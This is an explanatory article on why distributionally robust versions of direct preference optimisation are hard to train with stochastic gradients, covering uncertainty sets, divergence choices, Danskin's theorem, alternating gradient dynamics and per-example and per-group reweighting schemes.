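# Why distributionally robust preference objectives are hard to optimise with stochastic gradients

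## What is the min-max objective, and who is the adversary?

Developers usually finish training a language model with human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they picked. Ordinarily, the algorithm minimises the model's average error over all the comparisons in the dataset. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the worst case, which is the largest average error the model would have under any distribution of comparisons within a chosen distance of the data.

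Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the min-max idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied it to preference training. In their objective, one player chooses the model's parameters to make the loss small, while an adversary chooses a probability distribution to make it large. The adversary's distribution has no parameters to adjust and supplies no samples, so the usual alternating gradient steps do not apply without modification.

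### From a comparison to a loss

A preference example $z=(s,a^1,a^2,y)$ consists of a prompt $s$, two responses $a^1$ and $a^2$, and a label $y$ that records which response a human labeller preferred. Typically, a language model already trained on good sample answers writes both responses.

Learning from such labels requires some account of how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response has an unobserved reward $r(s,a)$ and the chance of preferring one response depends on the gap between the two rewards:

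$$\Pr(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid s)=\frac{e^{r(s,a^1)}}{e^{r(s,a^1)}+e^{r(s,a^2)}}=\sigma\big(r(s,a^1)-r(s,a^2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a reward gap of 2 gives the higher-reward response about an 88% chance. Using one reward function for everybody is a strong assumption. On any single pair, a population split evenly between two firmly opposed camps produces the same label frequencies as a population with no preference.

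The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (usually the model from which training starts). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. The penalised problem has a known solution: the best model gives response $a$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}/Z(s)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

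$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

Computing $Z(s)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, and the difference is all that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is the DPO loss (for direct preference optimization) of a single example, with $a^w$ the preferred response and $a^l$ the rejected one:

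$$\ell(z;\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid s)}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the model answers $s$ with $a$. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to it and a small one lets it go further. The loss formula has the same effect, since the model must shift the log-odds between the two responses ten times as far at $\beta=0.1$ as at $\beta=1$ to reach the same loss.

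A loss of $\ell$ means that the model, interpreted as a Bradley-Terry preference model, gives probability $e^{-\ell}$ to the label the human chose. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so it gives each label probability $1/2$, and every example has loss $\log 2\approx 0.693$.

Suppose that partway through training the model has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0 on four comparisons. The corresponding probabilities are 82%, 67%, 50% and 14%. The model ranks the first two pairs as the labellers did, is neutral on the third, and ranks the fourth the wrong way round with some confidence. The average loss, which ordinary DPO tries to lower, is 0.825. Rafailov and colleagues note that the gradient already gives more weight to badly ranked pairs, since each example's contribution carries the factor $1-e^{-\ell}$ (0.18 for the first comparison, 0.86 for the fourth). That factor comes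 from the shape of the loss, and the objective still counts all four comparisons equally.

### Why the preferences met in use may differ

Averaging over the dataset makes sense if future users resemble the people who labelled it. According to *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), DPO implicitly assumes that preferences follow the same distribution in training and deployment.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who feels stressed at work and wants advice on coping and staying productive. One response offers comfort, telling the user that they're doing well and should breathe and be kind to themselves. The other gives practical advice, such as setting priorities and talking to the manager. If most of the labellers prefer comfort, DPO produces a comforting model, which does badly when deployed among people who prefer practical advice. The prompt and both responses are the same as in training,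 and only the label has changed. This is preference shift, a difference between the preferences in the training data and those of the people who later use the model.

The illustration is hypothetical, but there is good evidence that people differ in this way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, some of which the researchers had selected to lean towards opposite values, such as traditional and secular. Choices varied widely within each country, so a shift can occur within one country if the mix of users changes.

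Evidence for change over time is more mixed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a separate model on each participant's moral choices in one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. For some participants the error rate grew with time in three of four settings. On the other side, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet among voters who did pick a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend at all. DPO learns only from which response won, so drift of this kind should barely touch it. (A flat total could still hide opposite movements in different groups of voters.)

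Prompts shift as well. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned models on real user prompts from one period, group of users or region, then tested them on prompts from another. They compared these models with models trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of the head-to-head comparisons on average, whereas two equally good models would each lose at most half. All the models learned by imitating sample answers and never saw preference labels, so the result only concerns shifts in prompts.

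Jian and Yang make this distinction by setting separate limits on changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the labels given a prompt and two responses. Xu and colleagues set one limit for the whole data point $z$, so their adversary can apply the allowed change to any part of the example.

### The game

Call the distribution that generated the preference data the nominal distribution, $P^{\circ}$. Nobody knows it exactly, so algorithms work with its empirical version, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ examples in the dataset. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the nominal one, by some measure of distance $D$:

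$$\mathcal P(\rho)=\{P : D(P,P^{\circ})\le\rho\}.$$

The robust objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P(\rho)}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed at some $\theta$, so every example has a definite loss. The adversary chooses the distribution in the uncertainty set with the highest expected loss. This is the worst-case distribution, and its expected loss is the robust loss at $\theta$. The outer minimisation searches for the parameters with the lowest robust loss. The adversary moves second because the maximum is inside the minimum, so a change in the model can change the worst-case distribution too.

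"Adversary" is a name for the inner maximisation, not for an attacker or a second neural network. Kuhn and colleagues call this maximisation "nature's subproblem" and single it out as the feature that separates distributionally robust optimisation from other kinds of optimisation.

Suppose the four comparisons start with a weight of 0.25 each, and the adversary may move at most 0.15 of the total weight among them. The best move shifts 0.15 from the comparison with loss 0.2 to the one with loss 2.0, for weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. The expected loss rises from 0.825 to 1.095. With no limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the fourth comparison, and the expected loss would reach 2.0.

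A second candidate model has losses of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 on the same comparisons. Its average loss of 0.875 is higher than the first model's, so the first model is better under ordinary DPO. Against an adversary with the same allowance, the second model's robust loss is 0.935, well below the first model's 1.095, so the second is better under the robust objective. It is somewhat less accurate on pairs that the first model ranked well, but it avoids a serious error on the fourth pair.

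Whether that is a good trade depends on the radius. At $\rho=0$ the set contains only the nominal distribution, and the objective is ordinary DPO. If the real users' distribution lies anywhere in the set, the model's expected loss on them is no higher than the robust loss. A larger radius extends this guarantee to more distributions, but it also means training for populations the model may never encounter. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists lower average utility among the limitations of robust DPO. The training data alone cannot show how far future users will differ from past labellers, so choosing the radius is partly a matter of judgement.

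### Four distances, and one large difference between them

The other choice is the distance $D$. Four measures matter here, written below for distributions over a discrete set of examples.

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the adversary's distribution: $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^{\circ})=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{P^{\circ}(z)}$.
- The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of that ratio from 1, this time under the nominal distribution: $\chi^2(P,P^{\circ})=\sum_z P^{\circ}(z)\left(\frac{P(z)}{P^{\circ}(z)}-1\right)^2$. Some authors halve it, so a radius from one paper may not carry over to another.
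- Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event: $\mathrm{TV}(P,P^{\circ})=\frac12\sum_z|P(z)-P^{\circ}(z)|$.
- The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, given a ground distance $d(z,z')$ between individual examples: $W_p(P,P^{\circ})=\left(\min_\gamma \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}[d(z,z')^p]\right)^{1/p}$. Here $\gamma$ ranges over the plans for carrying probability from one to the other, and $p\ge 1$ sets how heavily long moves count. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand, with $\gamma$ as the instructions for shovelling one into the shape of the other.

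Even among the first three, the choice changes which weights the adversary can use. The move above, to weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, has a total variation of 0.15, a chi-squared of 0.18 and a KL of 0.096. Taking the same total weight from two comparisons instead of one, for weights of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, leaves total variation at 0.15 but lowers chi-squared to 0.14 and KL to 0.067. The expected loss is then 1.085. A KL radius of 0.07 therefore allows the second set of weights but not the first.

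A larger difference is whether the adversary can use examples that are not in the data. The KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite if $P$ gives any weight to an example that has none under the nominal distribution. If such a set is centred on the empirical distribution, the adversary can therefore only reweight the $n$ examples in the data, and the robust loss of the first model on the four comparisons cannot exceed 2.0, whatever the radius. Total variation does not impose this restriction, although Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature adds it as a separate constraint. A Wasserstein adversary can move probability to new examples, but moving it farther uses up more of the radius. If any two different examples are treated as distance 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ reduces to total variation. Jian and Yang use this identity for the proportions of their user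 groups.

Reversing the label on the comparison with loss 0.2, while keeping the prompt and responses the same, raises its loss to about 1.71, because the model gave the original label a probability of 82%. The average loss over the four comparisons rises to 1.20. This is the same shift as in the work-stress illustration. A Wasserstein adversary can make it if the radius is large enough to cover the transport cost of reversing a label. A KL adversary working from the dataset cannot, unless the dataset also contains the same pair with the opposite label. This restriction comes only from using a sample. Under Bradley-Terry, both labels always have some probability, so a KL set around the true nominal distribution includes label reversals, while one around a dataset with a single label per pair does not.

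Reweighting can still help with shifts in taste by giving more weight to other prompts on which some labellers did choose practical advice, but only if the data contains such examples. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 leading models and found that on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. If the responses all lean the same way, labellers can't express the opposite preference, and reweighting their choices can't recover it.

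That seems to favour Wasserstein sets, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues for them, partly because they gave more realistic worst cases in its numerical tests. Those tests did not involve language, where the ground distance is much harder to choose. Dong warns that the transport cost may not match human judgements of similarity, and stresses that the type of set and the radius together determine which shifts a model is protected against. For preference data, somebody has to decide how much rewording of a prompt should have the same transport cost as one reversed label.

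## What does gradient descent need that this adversary does not supply?

The standard way to train two opposed players is the alternating gradient method, which requires both players to be lists of numbers. Let $\theta$ hold the model's parameters and $\phi$ the adversary's, and let $f(\theta,\phi)$ be the quantity that the model lowers and the adversary raises. The adversary has to keep $\phi$ inside an allowed set $\Phi$. One round of the method has four lines:

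1. Hold $\phi_t$ fixed and estimate the gradient of $f$ with respect to $\theta$ from a batch of examples.
2. Step down it: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_t,\phi_t)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Hold the new $\theta_{t+1}$ fixed and estimate the gradient of $f$ with respect to $\phi$.
4. Step up it, then project, which means moving to the nearest point of $\Phi$ if the step has landed outside: $\phi_{t+1}=\Pi_\Phi\big(\phi_t+\eta\,\nabla_\phi f(\theta_{t+1},\phi_t)\big)$.

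A simultaneous version also exists, in which line 3 uses the old $\theta_t$.

In the robust objective, $f$ is the expected loss under the adversary's distribution $P_\phi$. So the method needs a vector $\phi$ that determines this distribution and is short enough to store, and a projection fast enough to run every round. It also needs samples from $P_\phi$, because the batch in line 1 has to represent the adversary's current distribution. Samples from another distribution can be used if each is weighted correctly.

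### Two games that supply all of this

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known case. One neural network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) describes the game in terms that match the list above. Each player is a vector of network parameters. Some versions limit the discriminator by clipping its parameters to a fixed range, a projection that takes very little computation. Samples are also plentiful, because the dataset supplies real images and the generator turns random noise into as many fake ones as the batch requires.

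Adversarial training on images is closer to the robust objective, since its inner player also looks for bad cases near the data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard version, in which the adversary adds a small perturbation to each training image. On a dataset of handwritten digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary's vector is the list of pixel changes, and projection clips any change beyond that limit. For each image, the algorithm started from a random perturbation, took 40 ascent steps of 0.01 per pixel, and used the perturbed image for one ordinary descent step on the network. A network trained without this procedure fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest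 attack tested.

The algorithm made the adversarial images, with no existing dataset of them. It could do this because pixel values vary continuously and the loss has a gradient with respect to each of them.

### What Xu and colleagues say is missing

Xu and colleagues argue that their robust DPO objective cannot be optimised directly with alternating gradients, for two reasons. The adversary's distribution is not parameterised, so an algorithm cannot control it directly. The preference data also come from the nominal distribution, so there are no samples from any other member of the uncertainty set. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace the DPO loss with a squared error on the difference in reward between two responses. They give the same two reasons for their own objective, crediting Xu and colleagues.

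Xu and colleagues also claim elsewhere that the non-convex min-max problem makes alternating methods "unstable and impractical" at the scale of language models. That may well be right, but their main experiments don't test it, because they compare the robust methods with ordinary DPO and include no alternating method.

The adversary's missing parameters are a problem of size. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A distribution over them is a vector with that many entries, which is finite but too large for any computer to store. An adversary that only reweights the dataset needs just $n$ entries, one per example, and a preference dataset rarely has more than a few million examples. So the statement that the adversary has no parameters is too strong for KL and chi-squared sets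 centred on the dataset. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) includes an alternating gradient algorithm whose adversary is a vector of weights, and Dong mentions alternating between weight and model steps for preference training, though only as an approximate method.

### The gradient at the exact worst case

Another approach needs no ascent steps. In each round, it solves the inner maximisation completely, then takes one descent step for the model. A theorem John Danskin published in 1967 gives the gradient for that step.

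*Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) states it in a form general enough for distributions. Write $h(\theta,P)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)]$ for the expected loss and $R(\theta)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P(\rho)}h(\theta,P)$ for the robust loss. The theorem has these conditions:

- The uncertainty set is non-empty and compact. If there are finitely many possible examples, compact means closed and bounded.
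- For every $P$ in the set, $h$ is differentiable in $\theta$, and its gradient varies continuously with $\theta$ and $P$ together.

Then $R$ has a slope in every direction $r$, namely

$$R'(\theta;r)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P^*(\theta)} r^\top\nabla_\theta h(\theta,P),$$

where $\mathcal P^*(\theta)$ contains all the worst-case distributions at $\theta$. If there is only one, $P^*$, the robust loss is differentiable there and

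$$\nabla R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

To compute the gradient, we find the worst-case distribution $P^*$, hold it fixed, and differentiate the expected loss with respect to $\theta$. We can ignore the effect of $\theta$ on $P^*$ because $P^*$ is already the adversary's best choice, so a small change in it does not increase the expected loss to first order.

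In the earlier example with four comparisons, the adversary's best weights were 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. If $g_1,\dots,g_4$ are the gradients of the four losses, the gradient of the robust loss is $0.10g_1+0.25g_2+0.25g_3+0.40g_4$. Ordinary DPO would weight each gradient by 0.25.

Compactness can fail. For this reason, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), whose adversary is a distribution over perturbations, adds its own assumptions rather than applying the theorem directly. Compactness is easier to satisfy for text, because a cap on length leaves finitely many possible examples. Differentiability depends on the network, since some common components have kinks.

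The condition of a single worst case does not always hold. At the start of DPO training every example has the same loss, so every distribution in the uncertainty set is a worst case. After that, whether the worst case is unique depends on the set. A KL adversary that reweights the data has a single worst case unless all the losses are equal, or the radius is so large that it can put all its weight on examples tied for the highest loss. With total variation, a tie between two examples often gives several worst cases, because the adversary can take weight from either one.

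Ties matter because following the gradient at one worst case may increase the robust loss. Suppose two distributions tie for the worst case, and the gradients of the expected loss under them are $(2,0)$ and $(-1,2)$. A small step against the first gradient, in the direction $(-2,0)$, lowers the expected loss under the first distribution but raises it under the second. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it goes up. A small step in the direction $(-1,-1)$ would have lowered both. Mądry and colleagues had claimed, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any one solution of the inner problem gives a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this corollary with a similar counterexample for adversarial training.

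The theorem also requires the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the gradient at a wrongly chosen inner point can be zero, so descent stops even though the robust loss could still fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to adversarial training, where the inner solution is approximate, but reports good robustness in practice. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge this limit, but when they restarted the inner ascent from 100,000 random points on each of five images, they found maxima with very similar losses, and the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. This is decent evidence that approximate maximisers are good enough for images, but it offers little support for the same conclusion about an adversary that chooses among texts.

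For preference data, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximation by giving the adversary much less freedom. The adversary may change only the probability that one response beats the other, so its best choice can be computed with a formula. Substituting that choice into the DPO gradient gives an unbiased estimate of the robust gradient.

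### Gradient and supremum

A remark by Xu and colleagues might seem to contradict all this. They note that for the Wasserstein version of the robust loss

$$\nabla_\theta\Big(\sup_P\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)]\Big)\neq\sup_P\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A reader could easily take this to mean that the robust loss has no usable gradient. What it rules out is a particular shortcut, which is to compute the gradient under every distribution and then take the largest. Suppose that $\theta$ is a single number and the set contains two distributions. Under one the expected loss is 1.0 with slope $-2$, and under the other it is 0.8 with slope $3$. The robust loss is 1.0 and its slope is $-2$, so the model should increase $\theta$. The supremum of the slopes is 3, which would send $\theta$ the other way. Danskin's theorem picks the distribution with the largest loss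 and uses whatever gradient it has. (With more than one parameter the gradients are vectors, and "the largest vector" has no meaning until somebody defines an order on them.)

Xu and colleagues make the remark to explain a statistical result. Their bound on the error in the estimated parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ as the dataset size $n$ grows, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, and they attribute the slower rate to losing a closed-form gradient that the standard proof relies on. Sahu and Wells repeat the remark for the same purpose, but later in their paper they select worst cases to construct a valid subgradient (a substitute for the gradient where a function has kinks), and use it to prove the faster rate for their own regression loss with a Wasserstein set. The inequality is therefore correct, but it does not prevent gradient descent when the worst case can be found.

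### Using nominal samples for another distribution

Danskin's gradient is an average under $P^*$, and the data come from $P^\circ$. Importance weighting converts one into the other:

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim P^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim P^\circ}\big[w(z)\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)\big],\qquad w(z)=\frac{P^*(z)}{P^\circ(z)}.$$

For the four comparisons, the importance weights are 0.4, 1, 1 and 1.6. An algorithm can draw comparisons from the dataset as usual, multiply the gradient of the first by 0.4 and that of the fourth by 1.6, and on average get exactly the robust gradient without sampling from $P^*$. Xu and colleagues' own KL algorithm similarly gives each example in the dataset a weight and minimises the weighted sum of losses. Their second reason, the lack of samples from other distributions, therefore does not apply to an adversary that only reweights the dataset,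 as long as the weights are known.

Even a neural network adversary can work this way. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) could have sampled from their adversary, but they used importance weights so that an adversary producing unrealistic text would not spoil the model's training. Their difficulty was with the projection, because keeping such a network within a fixed KL divergence of the data is itself a hard optimisation problem.

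The proviso about known weights matters because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with the losses of all the others, and computing it from a small batch introduces a bias. Large weights also make the gradient noisy. The average squared weight under the nominal distribution equals $1+\chi^2(P^*,P^\circ)$, which is 1.18 for the four comparisons. If the adversary puts all the weight on one example in a thousand, this average rises to 1,000, since about 999 in every 1,000 draws contribute nothing and the other has a weight of 1,000.

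Importance weighting fails with a Wasserstein set around the dataset, because the ratio $w(z)$ has a zero denominator for every example the adversary uses from outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues' objection applies in full in this case.

Even so, the algorithm mainly needs a way to find nearby examples with high losses, rather than more data. Anyone can reverse a label and compute the loss of the resulting example without asking a labeller, and the adversarial images of Mądry and colleagues did not come from a dataset either. With pixels, small gradient steps can find these examples. Tokens are discrete, so there is no path of slightly altered words between "calm" and "busy" for gradient steps to follow, and checking $10^{500}$ alternatives one by one is hopeless.

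### Alternation can fail even with full control

Suppose the adversary had a short vector, no constraints and exact gradients. The textbook test case is $f(x,y)=xy$, where one player changes $x$ to lower $f$ and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

From a point $(x,y)$, the simultaneous method moves in the direction $(-y,x)$. This is perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point, so every step ends slightly farther from the solution. By Pythagoras, the squared distance grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ per step, as Gidel and colleagues show. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance itself grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. A smaller step size only slows this growth, and *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) records that simultaneous steps diverge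 on such games at any step size.

The alternating method does better but still doesn't reach the solution. Its steps keep $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ exactly constant, so the iterates move around a nearly circular ellipse, completing a lap about every 63 steps at $\eta=0.1$. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) treats this as a form of energy conservation and proves that, with small enough steps, the iterates stay bounded and at least some minimum distance from the solution.

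One remedy is to report the average of all the points visited, which lies near the centre of the circle. Another is extrapolation, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then returns to the starting point and makes the real step with those gradients. The table gives the results for a start at distance 1 from the solution with $\eta=0.1$, calculated from the formulas of Gidel and colleagues and the conserved quantity above.

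| Method | Distance from the solution after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | about 145 |
| Alternating steps | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Average of the alternating steps | about 0.02 at most |
| Extrapolation | about 0.007 |

The expected loss $\sum_i q_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is linear in the adversary's weights $q_i$, just as $xy$ is linear in $y$, so the adversary's side has no curvature to damp the circling. The comparison has limits, since the weights must stay positive and sum to one, and the loss is far from linear in the model's parameters. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) deal with the constraint on the weights in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. They prove that the averaged strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, provided that some equilibrium gives every option positive probability. But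 their payoffs are linear in each player's choice, and the proof doesn't carry over to a neural network, where the average of many parameter vectors may be a worse model than any of them. Extrapolation needs no averaging, but in its basic form it doubles the number of gradient computations, which is a serious burden for a large model.

Solving the inner problem exactly also prevents the circling. If $y$ has to stay between $-1$ and $1$, its best choice is the sign of $x$, and the robust loss is $|x|$. Descent steps of 0.1 from $x=1$ bring $x$ to within 0.1 of zero in ten rounds, and shrinking the steps brings it closer. But the model has to move gradually. If $x$ has the same limits and jumps to its best reply each time, it goes to $-1$, then $y$ goes to $-1$, then $x$ goes to $1$, and the cycle never ends. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial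 Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail to converge in the same way when both players give best replies in turn, even for a linear classifier in a game that has a unique, robust equilibrium.

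## What happens when the adversary is given parameters?

The simplest way to give the adversary parameters is to store one weight for each training example. For a KL or chi-squared set centred on the dataset, this does not restrict the adversary's choices, because such an adversary can only reweight the examples. Other designs use a much shorter vector or a neural network, and these change which distributions the adversary can choose.

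### One weight per example

Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, developed an algorithm of this kind. The adversary's vector holds $n$ weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$, all starting at $1/n$. The gradient of the expected loss $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$ with respect to these weights is just the list of losses, so an exact ascent step would need the loss of every example in the dataset. Their algorithm estimates the list from a single example:

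1. Draw example $i$ with probability $p_i$.
2. Estimate the list of losses by putting $\ell_i/p_i$ in position $i$ and zero everywhere else.
3. Take an ascent step on the weights using this estimate, then project them back into the uncertainty set.
4. Take a descent step on the model using the gradient of $\ell_i$.

The four comparisons from earlier have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0 and weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. Drawing the fourth gives the estimate $(0,0,0,5)$, since $2.0/0.40=5$. This happens 40% of the time, so the last entry averages 2.0, which matches the fourth comparison's loss. The model's step needs no importance weight, because the algorithm already draws examples from the adversary's distribution.

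Dividing by $p_i$ can make the estimated loss very large when a weight is very small. If the first comparison's weight fell to 0.001, its estimated loss would be 200 on the rare occasions when it was sampled. For chi-squared sets, Namkoong and Duchi therefore set a minimum for every weight. They also store the weights in a balanced search tree whose nodes hold partial sums, so a projection takes around $\log n$ operations instead of recomputing all $n$ weights.

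For convex losses, they prove that the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust loss grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. However, their radius is $\rho/n$, which shrinks as the dataset grows. That suits their purpose of computing confidence bounds on the expected loss, but there is no reason to shrink a radius meant to cover preference shift.

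*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound of about $(1+\rho n)/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations for the algorithm with a fixed radius $\rho$. Computing every gradient at every step needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$. The weights in the example above have a chi-squared divergence of 0.18, or 0.09 in the halved version that the paper uses. With $n = 60{,}000$ comparisons and $\rho = 0.09$, the bound is about 5,400 times the one for ordinary training and about an eleventh of the one for computing every gradient. Once $\rho$ reaches about 1, sampling no longer reduces the number of evaluations.

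Those results are for convex problems, and the experiments used linear classifiers. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, adapted the idea to neural networks in an optimiser called ALSO. The model's step uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The adversary has a penalty for leaving its starting weights $\hat\pi$ instead of a fixed radius. Ignoring a momentum term, its update is

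$$\log\pi_i\ \leftarrow\ \log\pi_i+\gamma\Big(\hat\ell_i-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_i}{\hat\pi_i}\Big),$$

followed by rescaling so that the weights sum to one. Here $\hat\ell_i$ is the estimated loss, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the pull back towards $\hat\pi$. The momentum term is a cheap form of extrapolation: ALSO moves along twice the new gradient minus the old, so it needs only one gradient per step.

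Feoktistov and colleagues prove that ALSO approaches a point where the gradient of its penalised robust loss is small, even for non-convex losses. But the theorem requires a batch size proportional to the variance of the gradient estimates. When every example has its own weight, their bound on that variance grows as $n^2$, so the batch would have to be larger than the dataset. With $c$ groups of equal size, the bound grows as $c^2$ regardless of dataset size, so the theorem is much more useful for a few groups.

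In their tests with one weight per example, ALSO had the best average score on 11 of 14 tabular datasets, though its margin over the next method was under 1% on nine of those 11. It also did best at classifying images from two unbalanced classes, particularly when one class outnumbered the other by 30 to 1 or more. None of the tests used preference data.

Preference training often makes only one to three passes over the data, which is a problem for any method that keeps a weight for each example. The algorithm computes an example's loss only when it draws that example. In a single pass through shuffled data, each example still has its starting weight when it is drawn, apart from rescaling that affects all unseen examples equally. The ascent step changes the weight after the model's update has used it, and the example is never drawn again, so the new weight is never applied to it. The trained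 model is therefore close to the one ordinary DPO would produce.

Drawing examples at random in proportion to their weights, as Namkoong and Duchi do, helps only a little. In $n$ draws from nearly equal weights, about 37% of the examples are never drawn and another 37% are drawn exactly once. A second pass uses the new weights, but by then the losses they were computed from are out of date. With 60,000 comparisons in batches of 64, the model has been updated over 900 times since a given example's loss was last computed.

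### One weight per group

A shorter vector solves this problem. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2020) introduced Group DRO, which divides the data into known groups and gives the adversary one weight for each. If most batches contain examples from every group, one pass over the same 60,000 comparisons updates each weight more than 900 times.

The uncertainty set now contains every mixture of the groups. Since the expected loss is linear in the mixture weights, the adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the robust loss is that group's average loss. Group DRO approaches this choice gradually, with an exponentiated update:

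$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}}.$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the current loss of group $g$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay positive and sum to one, so the algorithm needs no separate projection. It then updates the model with a descent step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

Suppose one group of labellers prefers comforting answers and has an average loss of 0.4, while another prefers practical advice and has an average loss of 1.2. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5. With $\eta=0.1$, one update moves the weights to 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, the weights would reach 0.17 and 0.83. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

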